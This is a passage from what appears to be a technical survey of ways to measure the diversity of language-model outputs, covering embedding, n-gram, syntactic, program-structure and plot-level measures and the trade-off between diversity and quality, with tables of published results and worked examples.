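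Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance. They recommend Chamfer Distance or MST Dispersion for variety, Graph Entropy for balance and MST Dispersion for disparity. For general use, they prefer Graph Entropy, followed by the Vendi Score. However, their evidence concerns the ordering of large collections of sentences, which differs from measuring the spread of ten answers to one prompt. Their benchmark also has no series in which all the distances shrink together. Graph Entropy cannot detect this change, which is likely when a model starts to repeat itself, so the Vendi Score is the safer choice for repeated answers.

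### Meaning and style in the vectors

Every formula measures spread in whatever the encoder represents, whether meaning or style. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics, using one encoder for meaning and one for style.

| Measure | Meaning: people | Meaning: models | Style: people | Style: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
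| Vendi Score | 89.0 | 83.8 | 3.3 | 1.57 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.348 | 0.089 |
| Graph Entropy | 5,539.1 | 5,538.9 | 5,369.2 | 5,319.6 |

The two collections are almost equally diverse in meaning. In style, the human essays have about twice the Vendi Score and four times the mean pairwise distance. Graph Entropy differs by less than 1% even in style, as expected, because it ignores the overall scale of the distances. The columns for meaning and style are not comparable, because each encoder has its own typical similarities.

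Each collection pools essays on many topics, and two essays on different topics are far apart in meaning whoever wrote them. These pairs probably account for most of the semantic score, so the result does not show that models match people in the range of their ideas on a given topic. A fair test of that would compute the score for each prompt separately and then average the scores.

An encoder meant to capture meaning can also respond to wording. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) give two examples from a study of fitness products. Two people used different words to suggest eating more fruit, and their ideas had a similarity of only 0.37. A language model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71 because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. If people vary their phrasing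 more than models do, such errors overstate the diversity of people's ideas and understate the diversity of models' ideas.

To avoid this, Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o label the content of each idea with one of nine areas of fitness, one of nine psychological needs and one of ten product forms. They compared 99 people with 99 separate GPT-4o sessions, each of which produced ten ideas. They repeatedly drew ten people and ten sessions, which gave 100 ideas per group, and applied three measures based on the labels and two based on embeddings.

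| Measure | People | GPT-4o | Standardized gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels: categories used, out of 28 | 26.3 | 18.8 | 6.8 |
| Labels: combinations of categories used | 59.2 | 39.5 | 5.0 |
| Labels: average number of dimensions on which two ideas differ | 2.40 | 2.05 | 6.6 |
| Embeddings: share of unique concepts | 99.3% | 86.4% | 4.6 |
| Embeddings: distance from the average of the other ideas | 11.5 | 7.0 | 16.4 |

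The standardized gap is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation across draws. For the last measure, it is 2.4 to 3.3 times as large as for the three label-based measures. The other embedding method, which treats ideas with similarity above 0.8 as the same concept, gives a smaller gap than any of the label-based measures. Embeddings therefore don't always exaggerate the difference between people and models, and Deng and colleagues say that their comparison does not establish a correction factor.

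The 16.4 is so large partly because it comes from dividing by small standard deviations. The last measure hardly varied between draws, with a standard deviation of 0.37 for people and 0.12 for GPT-4o. People scored 64% higher than GPT-4o on this measure and 17% to 50% higher on the label-based ones. The people's ideas were therefore more diverse on all five measures, but the size of the gap varied. The labels also contain some error, since a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the same label as GPT-4o 76.9% of the time.

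### Tests on texts written by people

A diversity measure should give a higher score to a set of texts that people wrote to be diverse. Tevet and Berant built a test of this in 2021, and later researchers have reused it. For two of the test's collections, according to *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026), a crowd worker first wrote five different continuations of a text, which formed a high-diversity set. The worker then paraphrased one of the five five times, changing the form but not the content, to make a low-diversity set. A measure is accurate if a single cut-off score separates the high-diversity sets from the low-diversity ones.

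Khoriaty and colleagues used the test to evaluate a new measure that needs no embeddings. It relies on a base model's ability to pick up patterns from the text it has already processed. If the answers in a set are alike, the earlier ones make the later ones easier to predict. The calculation has four steps:

1. The base model processes all n answers in a row and gives a probability for every token. The surprise of an answer is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, given the prompt and the answers before it, divided by its length in bytes.
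2. The software repeats this for many random orders and averages the surprise at each position. The value at the last position, aₙ, is the surprise that remains after the other n − 1 answers.
3. The base model also scores each answer on its own. If the average surprise is h bits per byte, the coherence C is 2⁻ʰ.
4. The diversity score is C × aₙ.

The score includes coherence, C, because random characters are always surprising and would otherwise count as the most diverse output. Suppose the answers average 1 bit per byte on their own, so C = 0.5. If the other answers barely help predict an answer and aₙ is 0.8, the score is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If the answers are nearly copies of each other and aₙ falls to 0.1, the score is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

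The table shows the share of sets that each measure classified correctly with the best possible cut-off. The tasks were continuing a short prompt, replying in a dialogue and finishing a story. SentBERT is a sentence encoder, and Tevet and Berant averaged its similarity scores over pairs of responses. Distinct-n counts distinct word sequences. "Nuggets" is a harder subset of McDiv, the main collection.

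| Collection and task | SentBERT | Progressive surprise | distinct-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDiv, prompt | 89.7% | 84.6% | 74.6% |
| McDiv, dialogue | 83.0% | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| McDiv, story | 86.7% | 71.7% | 74.4% |
| Nuggets, prompt | 85.0% | 78.5% | 51.4% |
| Nuggets, dialogue | 75.8% | 64.9% | 50.7% |
| Nuggets, story | 80.3% | 63.4% | 51.0% |

On the nuggets, the word-based score did little better than chance, while embeddings still separated most of the sets. This is good evidence that embeddings capture differences in content that word counts miss. The SentBERT score is a form of mean pairwise distance, which did poorly on EmbDivBench, but the two results are compatible. Telling five paraphrases from five different continuations requires only a rough measure of similarity, whereas ordering large collections with 10, 20 or 30 topics requires a much finer one.

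Progressive surprise was less accurate than SentBERT on every task, and even these results may be slightly inflated, because Khoriaty and colleagues chose the formula C × aₙ after seeing how several candidates performed on the whole test. They also found that the sets were flawed. Workers tended to pick a dramatic continuation to paraphrase, and a base model gives dramatic endings low probability even when all five say the same thing. Multiplying by coherence partly cancels this effect, so the coherence term may look more useful here than it would elsewhere. Replacing the base model, Qwen2.5-3B, with a 30-billion-parameter one did not close the gap with SentBERT.

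The ranking of measures also depends on the label they are tested against. Another part of Tevet and Berant's test labels each set with the temperature at which a model wrote it. On the prompt task, the rank correlation with temperature was 0.93 for aₙ alone and 0.92 for distinct-n, but only 0.75 for SentBERT. A high temperature changes the words more reliably than the ideas, so a measure can correlate strongly with temperature but detect differences in meaning poorly. Khoriaty and colleagues therefore treat this result as a sanity check.

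### Agreement among embeddings, word sequences and judges

Some researchers ask a language model to rate a set's diversity instead of calculating it with a formula. In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) compared such ratings with two automatic measures on 5,809 sets of ten answers. Three small models wrote the answers, using five sampling or prompting methods on four collections of prompts (60 combinations). The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rated each set from 1 to 5. One automatic measure was the mean pairwise distance between the answers' embeddings. The other was the share of an answer's words that are not part of any 5- to 12-word sequence found in another answer.

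| Measures compared | Averages of the 60 combinations | Individual sets | Sets for the same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and embeddings | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Judge and word sequences | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Embeddings and word sequences | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

These rank correlations are high enough that a large difference between two methods will usually appear on all three measures, but too low for one measure to replace another. The word-sequence score nearly reached its maximum once the judge's rating reached 2 or 3, while the embedding distance kept rising up to a rating of 5. Ten answers can avoid sharing long phrases and still repeat an idea, so the word-sequence score is of little use for comparing sets whose wording already varies.

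Random error does not explain the disagreement between the averages. When Chen and colleagues split the prompts into two random halves, each of the three measures gave averages that correlated at 0.97 or higher between the halves. The measures must therefore capture partly different things. This argument does not extend to individual sets, where a single rating from 1 to 5 could still be noisy.

The judge is not a reliable standard for the other two measures. Chen and colleagues had five language models rate the same 95 sets, all from one model and one prompting method. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.39 for diversity, 0.59 for the quality of single answers and 0.65 for their novelty. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge in the main comparison, agreed least with the other models and rated diversity 0.6 to 1.2 points higher on average. Sets from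 a single method may be similarly diverse, which would lower the agreement. Even so, a moderate correlation between embeddings and one judge could be due as much to errors in the judge's ratings as to errors in the embedding measure. Chen and colleagues did not compare any of the measures with human ratings.

### Length, number of outputs and choice of encoder

Encoders have a maximum input length. In the study by Chen and colleagues, two encoders accepted up to 8,192 tokens, but the third, all-mpnet-base-v2, cut off everything after 384, which is less than a page of English. Two stories with the same opening page and different endings would then have identical embeddings, while stories with varied openings and the same plot could seem more different than they are. The software of Su, Velayuthan and colleagues can instead split a long text into chunks, embed each one and pool the results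 into a single vector. This covers the whole text, but pooling can blur the order of events and any detail that appears in only one chunk.

Differences in length can distort a comparison even when nothing is cut off. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues therefore used only lines of 201 to 300 characters in their test with mixed sources. Progressive surprise has a similar problem, because a base model predicts the later parts of a text more easily than its beginning, so longer answers have less surprise per byte. When Khoriaty and colleagues compared models with this measure, they cut all answers to a prompt to the same number of bytes. They then had to drop the 111 of 300 prompts for which this common length was under 50 bytes.

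Some formulas depend on the number of outputs. Mean pairwise distance stays about the same as the sample grows, because it estimates the expected distance between two random draws. The Vendi Score can rise with sample size even when the model has not become more diverse. If every pair of outputs has a similarity of 4/9, the score is 6.0 for ten outputs and 9.4 for twenty. Graph Entropy and MST Dispersion also grow with the set, because they are sums over all of it. Scores on the last three measures are comparable only between sets of the same size.

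Studies differ on how much the choice of encoder matters. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis with three encoders, and the average diversity scores of the 60 combinations correlated at 0.87 to 0.98 between encoders. The choice still affected agreement with the judge, which ranged from 0.52 to 0.67. Su and colleagues found larger effects on Wikipedia sentences. Mean pairwise distance tracked variety and balance weakly with MiniLM and reasonably well with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. With a third encoder, E5, it tracked balance strongly but variety weakly. Graph Entropy's correlation with disparity fell from 0.80 with MiniLM to 0.50 with Qwen3.

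The five methods that Chen and colleagues compared differ greatly in diversity, and almost any encoder for meaning will detect that. The benchmark changes one property at a time, in smaller steps, so the peculiarities of each vector space affect the results more. A large difference between two models is therefore unlikely to depend on the encoder, while a small one may disappear or reverse with another. Checking this with a second encoder takes little extra work, because the outputs already exist and only the vectors need to be recomputed.

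## Measures of wording, grammar and plot

Measures of form are based on particular features of a text, such as word sequences, sentence structure, the layout of a program or the order of events in a story. They can therefore show what two texts have in common, which a score based on embeddings doesn't.

### Word sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of n words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of texts divided by the total number of n-grams. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) introduced the measure as part of work to stop chatbots from answering every message with a safe reply such as "I don't know".

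The sentences "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" each contain three word pairs. They share "time is" and "is a", which leaves four different pairs out of six, so Distinct-2 is 4/6 = 0.67. "Time is a river" and "Years flow like water" share no pairs, so their Distinct-2 is 1, the maximum. The two sentences that express the same idea therefore score higher than the two that express different ideas.

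Distinct-n also falls as texts get longer, because common words soon repeat. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, point out that psychologists noticed this in the 1940s, when they used the same ratio to study speech. Liu and colleagues' correction, expectation-adjusted Distinct (EAD), changes the denominator:

EAD = N / (V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)ᶜ])

EAD divides N, the number of different words in a text, by the number of different words that C random draws would produce on average if all V words in the vocabulary were equally likely. C is the total number of words in the text. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, 500 random draws give about 394 different words, and 5,000 draws give about 993. Distinct-1 (N/C) falls from 0.79 to 0.20 although the source of the words has not changed, while EAD is 1 in both cases.

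Real words are far from equally likely, so the correction is only approximate. EAD stayed stable across lengths on film subtitles but still fell with length on Twitter posts. Liu and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate the diversity of replies from ten dialogue systems. On everyday conversations, the rank correlation with these ratings was 0.42 for Distinct-1 and 0.62 for EAD. On subtitles, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.65. Ten systems are too few to establish how large the improvement is, but the argument for correcting for length doesn't depend on the ratings.

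Another solution is to compare each text only with others of the same length. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) does this with 800,000 stories by two small models. For each word count, it divides the stories' diversity scores into ten equal groups, then rates a new story by the group its diversity score would fall into. This works with any diversity measure, including those that favour long texts.

*Texygen* (2018) introduced Self-BLEU, which is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that measures the share of a text's n-grams that also occur in reference texts. Self-BLEU computes BLEU for each output, with all the others as references, and averages the scores, so a lower score means more diversity. For the river and thief sentences, 3/4 of the words and 2/3 of the word pairs overlap. BLEU takes the geometric mean, √(3/4 × 2/3) = 0.71. For "Time is a river" and "Years flow like water", the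 score is 0.

Self-BLEU scores depend on the longest n-gram included. *Texygen* compared several early text generators, including SeqGAN and TextGAN. With sequences of up to two words, SeqGAN scored 0.950 and TextGAN 0.942, which makes SeqGAN look slightly more repetitive. With sequences of up to five words, they scored 0.489 and 0.746, which makes SeqGAN look much less repetitive. Self-BLEU is also slow, because 1,000 outputs require almost a million comparisons. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites work in which Self-BLEU failed to detect mode collapse.

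File compression is a faster alternative. Programs such as gzip shorten a file by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier copies, so repetitive text shrinks more. The compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found that this ratio captures much the same information as slower measures of n-gram overlap. The paper recommends reporting it with Self-BLEU and the repetition of long n-grams, because the three correlate only weakly with one another.

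### Recurring words in a million poems

Word counts are most informative when the sample is very large. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and had 19 models write a prompt for each combination. Sixteen open-weight models then each wrote a poem for every prompt, for a total of 1.13 million poems.

Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the smallest Ministral 3 model used it in 65%. Other words were common in only one model family. Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66% of its poems. Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush", and GPT-OSS models began 7.9% of theirs with "in the hush". Six of the most frequent openings across the models started with "beneath the".

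A reader of a few poems would probably miss this repetition. If 16.8% of a model's poems share an opening and the draws are independent, the chance that at least two poems have it is 7.5% in a sample of three and 20% in a sample of five. For the GPT-OSS opening, the chance with three poems is under 2%. A reader might well see "light" several times, but the word is too ordinary to stand out in any single poem.

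Small samples also understate how much a model can vary. Each model produced between 9,817 and 20,077 different rhyming pairs (counting only rhymes at most two lines apart), but the most common 1% of pairs made up 30.7% to 49.8% of all occurrences. For content words, the top 1% made up 46.3% to 61.5%. Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models are "lazy", meaning they have a large vocabulary but rarely use most of it.

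In 1,442 published poems by people, the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up only 11.9% of all pairs used, and the most common 1% of content words made up 24.9% of all content words. Part of the gap between people and models comes from sample size. Each model wrote about 70,000 poems, and a larger collection contains more rare words, so its top 1% includes more of the common ones. Drawing 1,442 poems from each model would give a fairer comparison. Some of the rare words are also errors, such as "unwavsystem", where OLMo apparently wrote "system" instead of an apostrophe in "unwav'ring".

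### Grammatical templates

Sentences can share a grammatical pattern without sharing many words. To find such patterns, software tags each word with its part of speech. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" both have the tags determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) call a sequence of tags a template if it recurs often enough in a collection of texts. They looked for templates of four to eight tags and generally kept the 100 most common.

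The template rate is the share of texts with at least one template. Templates per token divides the average number of templates in a text by its average length. The tag compression ratio applies gzip to the tags instead of the words. Shaib and colleagues used all three measures on summaries of film reviews. About 95% of the models' summaries contained a template of six tags, compared with 38% of the human texts. The human figure averages professional summaries (46.4%) and the original reviews (29.3%), so the professional summaries alone are a better comparison for the models' summaries.

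| Author of the summaries | Template rate | Templates per token | Tag compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46.4% | 0.040 | 5.31 |
| OLMo-7B | 97.0% | 0.041 | 6.45 |
| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 0.041 | 6.11 |
| Llama-3-70B | 99.2% | 0.151 | 6.39 |

After adjusting for text length, OLMo and GPT-4o use templates at almost the same rate as people, while Llama-3-70B uses many more. The unadjusted template rate is far higher for all three models than for people, but a longer text has more chances to contain a template. The compression ratio is also higher for every model than for people, so the models' grammar seems more repetitive overall, though by less than the unadjusted template rate suggests.

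Template rates also depend on genre. Reviews of medical evidence follow a fixed format, so templates are common even in those written by people. They appeared in 83.3% of the human texts and 74.0% of OLMo's. A model's template rate should therefore be compared with the rate in human texts of the same genre.

Many of the patterns come from the training data. Shaib and colleagues found 75% of OLMo's templates among the most common tag sequences in a 10-billion-token sample of its pretraining text, compared with 34% of other sequences chosen at random. The share of film summaries with a template stayed close to 97% across different temperature and top-p settings.

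### Comparing sentence trees

Tag sequences only record which words stand next to each other, while a parse tree also records which word depends on which. In "The old river floods", "the" and "old" depend on "river", which depends on "floods". *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) compares such trees using the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel. This method labels each word with its part of speech, then repeatedly adds the labels of the words linked to it in the tree, so that each label describes a larger piece of the tree. Two trees are similar if they share many labels. Syntactic diversity is the average distance between the trees of all pairs of sentences.

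Guo and colleagues tested six models of around 7 billion parameters on five tasks, from translation to story writing, with 10,000 prompts per task. They measured lexical diversity as the average of Distinct-1, Distinct-2 and Distinct-3, and semantic diversity as the mean pairwise distance between sentence embeddings. Each model answered each prompt once, so all their diversity scores measure variation between answers to different prompts.

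Every model's stories were less diverse than people's on all three measures. In everyday conversation, the models' text had higher lexical and semantic diversity than the human text, but the human text consisted of simple dialogues written for people learning English.

For the stories, Guo and colleagues also compared the models' sentence trees with those of people. At least 99% of the models' trees fell within the human range, but the models covered only 35% (Llama) to 75% (Qwen) of the human trees. The models therefore wrote plausible sentences but used a narrower range of constructions. They used more phrases built like "its feathers stained with blood" and fewer like "the old woman down the street" than people did.

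Instruction-tuned models used more varied words than their base versions, but their grammar and meaning were less varied, especially their grammar. Karouzos and colleagues' Olmo 3 results show the same pattern for wording and meaning. Style embeddings are also sensitive to grammar, but unlike templates and trees, they don't show which construction is repeated.

### The structure of programs

Code has an exact grammar, so software can turn any valid program into a syntax tree unambiguously. Shypula and colleagues apply the idea behind Distinct-n to these trees, counting how many of their parts are distinct. They first replace all programmer-chosen names with standard ones, so that `total = total + x` and `s = s + n` have identical trees and renaming variables doesn't increase the score.

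Comparing programs' syntax trees doesn't reliably show whether the programs behave differently. A loop and an equivalent recursive function have different trees, while `a + b` and `a - b` have nearly the same tree but return different results. In Shypula and colleagues' tests, models trained on preferences, especially with reinforcement learning, wrote programs that were less varied in wording and structure but no less varied in what they computed.

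*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) compares programs by tree edit distance, a measure based on the number of changes needed to turn one tree into another, scaled from 0 to 1. The study includes only programs that pass the tests for a given problem, so they do the same job in different ways. It fine-tuned a model on solutions written one after another, each with the earlier ones in view. The average distance between solutions rose from 0.072 to 0.264 on one set of Python problems and from 0.051 to 0.286 on another. This variety may have little value for a user who wants any correct program, but it helps someone who wants to compare approaches.

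### Texts that answer the same questions

Two stories can have different characters, settings and sentences but still unfold in the same way. QUDsim, from Namuduri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *QUDSIM*, detects this by treating a text as a series of answers to implicit questions, which linguists call questions under discussion. It has four steps:

1. GPT-4o divides each text into segments and removes names, places and other specific details.
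2. It writes one or two questions that each segment answers, such as why someone has kept a secret.
3. For each question from the first text, it finds all the sentences in the second text that answer it. The score for a pair of segments is the share of these sentences that lie in the second segment, averaged over the first segment's questions.
4. It repeats this in the other direction and takes the harmonic mean of the two scores.

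Suppose four sentences in the second text answer a question from the first, and three of them are in the same segment. The score for that pair of segments is 0.75. If the score in the other direction is 0.5, the harmonic mean is 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6. Two segments match if the scores in both directions exceed a threshold.

Namuduri and colleagues tested QUDsim on 100 obituaries, stories and blog posts, 90 by three models and 10 by people. Six linguistics students produced reference matches for 3,584 pairs of segments. QUDsim's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false matches, was 0.38, compared with 0.29 for embeddings and 0.36 for GPT-4o-mini when asked directly how similar the structures were. QUDsim had an advantage because the students made their matches by answering the same kind of questions it uses, but its score was still low. The students also often disagreed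 about which sentences answered a question. QUDsim is better suited to comparing groups of texts than to judging a single pair.

This measure can detect plots that recur across prompts and models. In one example, a prompt asked for a story in which the head of NASA explains to the incoming president why it is a secret that the Earth is flat. A second prompt changed the secret to the Earth being the centre of the solar system. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote nearly the same plot for both, in which a leader learns the secret, hears why the public must not know and reflects on the burden of keeping it. GPT-4o also used this plot for the flat-Earth prompt. A person given that prompt wrote a series of memories instead, so the prompt did not dictate the plot.

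### Narrative functions

Researchers can also compare plots as sequences of standard events. In the 1920s, the Russian scholar Vladimir Propp described folk tales with 31 "functions", such as a hero's departure or a ban that someone breaks. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adapts his list to Chinese web fiction, based on a study of 100 popular novels. Its 34 functions include memory loss and the "golden finger", a gift that gives the hero unusual power.

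In a small case study, three models each continued a passage five times. Doubao's five continuations followed only two sequences of events. In both, bad news arrives, the character learns something, a helper appears and the hero gains an ability. The sequences differed only in the event before the helper appears, which was a fight in one and a loss of memory in the other. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 each produced five different sequences, although all of DeepSeek-R1's included a victory or defeat.

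An exact comparison of sequences would therefore give 2 different plots out of 5 for Doubao and 5 out of 5 for each of the other models, even though some of those plots share most of their events. The study is also too small to compare models with people, since nobody else continued the same passage. Ma and colleagues blame the repetition on the models' failure to understand narrative functions, because even the best models identified only 36% of them in a test. But writers can use a plot device without knowing its label in a new classification, so this test doesn't establish the cause.

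### Comparing stories by their components

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) makes a larger comparison with human writers, using 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum. Each prompt came with two human stories of 200 to 300 words, and ten models wrote two stories per prompt.

Each comparison used a reference story and two candidate stories for the same prompt. GPT-5 extracted the themes, actions and outcomes of each story in abstract terms, and an embedding model converted these into vectors. The method then chose the candidate closer to the reference. Its choices agreed with human judgments 82% of the time on 100 test cases, close to the 86% agreement between the human judges.

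If authorship made no difference, each candidate would be closer to the reference half the time. When the reference and one candidate came from the same model, that candidate was closer 80% to 90% of the time for most models. The lowest rate was 62.6%, for a version of OLMo 3 7B that had received only supervised fine-tuning. When a person wrote the reference, another person's story was closer only 30.8% of the time, and a model's story was closer the rest of the time.

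These percentages depend on which models are included. In a separate test with GPT-5 as the judge, the human candidate won 6.8% of the time against four leading models but 50.0% against the small OLMo models. The human stories were the same in both cases, but the OLMo stories were less like them, which made the human candidate more likely to win. The win rate is therefore evidence that people's plots vary more than a model's, but it doesn't measure how much more. The human stories also come from many authors, whereas each model is a single source.

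### How the levels come apart

A few constructed pairs show why no single measure of form is enough:

| Pair | Wording | Grammar | Meaning or topic | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Time is a river" and "Years flow like water" | different | different | same | none |
| "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" | mostly shared | same | different | none |
| A baker and an astronaut each find a letter from a dead parent, ignore it, then read it and forgive the parent | different | may differ | different | same |
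| The baker's story told in order, and told backwards from the moment of forgiveness | may overlap | may differ | same | same events, different order |

A model that only paraphrased would score well on Distinct-n but poorly on a measure of meaning. If it instead retold the baker's story with a new profession and setting each time, it would score well on both, because an embedding of the full text responds strongly to those details. Detecting this repetition would require comparing the plots.

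In real data, lexical diversity was also weakly correlated with the other two levels. Across Guo and colleagues' models and tasks, its correlation was 0.13 with syntactic diversity and −0.14 with semantic diversity. Syntactic and semantic diversity were more closely related, with a correlation of 0.55.

Measures of wording can detect copied phrases and favourite words, but not whether the ideas are new. Templates and parse trees can detect repetitive sentence structure, but a genre may require that repetition, and the content can still vary. Syntax trees distinguish ways of writing a program, but only running the program shows what it does. Plot measures come closest to a reader's sense of having heard a story before, but they rely on another language model to select which details to ignore. If the model removes too much detail, almost any two stories will look alike.

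Measures of form can't replace a reader's judgment of creativity. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected human ratings of 200 short stories, half by people and half by models, and compared them with seven automatic measures, including EAD and the three template measures. Most correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2. The highest positive correlation, 0.29, was between repetition in a story's sequence of tags and its rating for elaboration, perhaps because detailed descriptions often repeat a sentence pattern. The study measured variation within each story, so it didn't test how well the same measures capture differences between stories.

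## The trade-off between diversity and quality

Most of the measures described so far ignore whether an answer is any good. Researchers often describe diversity and quality as a trade-off, in which a model can gain one only by losing some of the other. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Random text is maximally diverse and useless.
2. Raising a model's temperature adds variety, but it also adds errors.
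3. Diversity therefore costs quality.

Many diversity measures give random text a high score. Strings of random characters, for example, share almost no word sequences, so their Distinct-n is close to 1. At the opposite extreme, a model could repeat one excellent answer forever. But these extremes don't determine what happens between them, where a model might be able to increase diversity without lowering quality by replacing its fifth river metaphor with an equally good comparison.

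The second premise is usually true because temperature affects every token. A higher temperature makes "thief" more likely at the start of a metaphor, which does no harm, but it also makes a misplaced bracket more likely in the middle of a program, which can stop the program from running. The risk grows with length. If each token of a 100-token program has a 0.1% chance of breaking it, about 90% of the programs will run (0.999¹⁰⁰). At 1% per token, 37% will run, and at 3%, 5% will.

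The conclusion often holds for one model at different temperatures. It does not follow for a comparison of two models.

### One model at different temperatures

The trade-off is exact if "quality" means how probable the model finds an answer. Let p(x) be the probability of answer x at a temperature of 1, and let q be any other distribution over the same answers. Suppose that someone wants both probable answers and high entropy, and chooses q to maximize

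Σ q(x) ln p(x) + t · H(q)

The objective is the average log-probability of the answers plus their entropy multiplied by a weight t. The distribution that maximizes it is q(x) ∝ p(x)^(1/t), which is the original distribution p at temperature t. No other distribution with the same entropy has a higher average log-probability. Ordinary sampling applies temperature to one token at a time, so it matches this solution exactly only for one-token answers.

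However, readers don't judge answers by their probability. Holtzman and colleagues found that the most probable text was bland and repetitive. The trade-off depends heavily on the link between probability and quality, as the earlier example with three possible metaphors shows. The table uses the same probabilities with two invented sets of ratings. In the first, the reader gives "river" 9 points, "thief" 6 and "weaver" 3. In the second, the ratings for "river" and "thief" are swapped.

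| Temperature | Effective number of metaphors | Average rating if "river" is best | Average rating if "thief" is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 8.4 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.3 |

More variety lowers quality when the model's most probable metaphor is also the best one, but when the second most probable is the best, a higher temperature slightly improves both variety and quality.

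Shypula and colleagues measured the trade-off for programs by varying the temperature of three Llama 3.1 models and counting the programs that both ran and differed in behaviour. This count was lower at very low temperatures, where a model repeats itself, and at very high ones, where too many programs fail. The distance between embeddings, by contrast, was highest for the base model, although very few of its programs ran. The base model's programs were also the most diverse by a second encoder's measure, and similarity ratings from GPT-4o-mini varied mostly with temperature, regardless of the programs' quality.

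### Two models with different curves

A plot with quality on one axis and diversity on the other can show the trade-off. Each temperature gives one point, and each model's points form a curve. Shypula and colleagues credit the idea of the trade-off in text generation to Hugh Zhang and colleagues, who used it in 2020 to compare sampling methods such as temperature and top-p.

A second model has its own curve, which can be better everywhere. In this invented example, diversity is the chance that two working programs behave differently:

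| Temperature | Model C: programs that run | Model C: diversity | Model D: programs that run | Model D: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.30 | 95% | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 35% | 0.60 | 85% | 0.65 |
| 1.2 | 10% | 0.80 | 60% | 0.85 |

Both models lose quality as they gain diversity. But model D at a temperature of 1.2 has higher quality and higher diversity than model C at any of the three settings.

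Models of similar quality can differ greatly in diversity. Karouzos and colleagues compared the Olmo 3 Think model, with its reasoning switched off, to RL-Zero-Math, a model from the same family trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems, but RL-Zero-Math's correct answers were twice as diverse.

A comparison at one temperature also covers only one point on each model's curve. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at 0.6, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0. Using the same setting controls for temperature, but the base model would probably give more varied and less accurate answers at 1.0.

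Researchers can also measure quality and diversity separately with precision and recall, which were adapted from work on image generators. Both compare a model's outputs with a reference collection, usually of human work. Precision is the share of outputs that resemble something in the collection, and recall is the share of the collection that the outputs cover. If people compare time to 20 different things equally often, a model that only writes good metaphors comparing time to a river has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/20. Random text has low values for both. These measures need a good reference collection, and a metaphor that nobody had written before would lower a model's precision.

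### Utility for a user who keeps asking

Two newer measures combine diversity and quality in a single number. For NoveltyBench, Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who reads a model's answers one at a time. After each answer, the user asks for another with probability p, called patience, and otherwise stops. A new answer is worth its quality u, on a scale from 1 to 10, while a repeat is worth nothing. For k answers, the score is

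Utility = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) · Σᵢ pⁱ⁻¹ · nᵢ · uᵢ

where nᵢ is 1 if answer i is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The fraction in front rescales the sum, so that k different answers worth 10 each score 10.

Suppose that the patience is 0.8 and a model gives three answers worth 8, 8 and 6, the second of which repeats the first:

- The first answer adds 8.
- The second would add 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, but adds 0 because it is a repeat.
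- The third adds 0.8² × 6 = 3.84.
- The sum is 11.84, and the fraction is 0.2/0.488 = 0.41, so the utility is 4.85.

If the second answer were new and also worth 8, the utility would be 7.48. If the answers stayed the same but the repeat came third instead of second, the utility would be 5.25, because the user would be more likely to reach the answer worth 6.

The benchmark uses ten answers and a patience of 0.8, which gives the first answer 22% of the total weight and the first three 55%. A model that repeats one perfect answer ten times therefore scores only 2.24. The table shows results for four of the 20 models tested:

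| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

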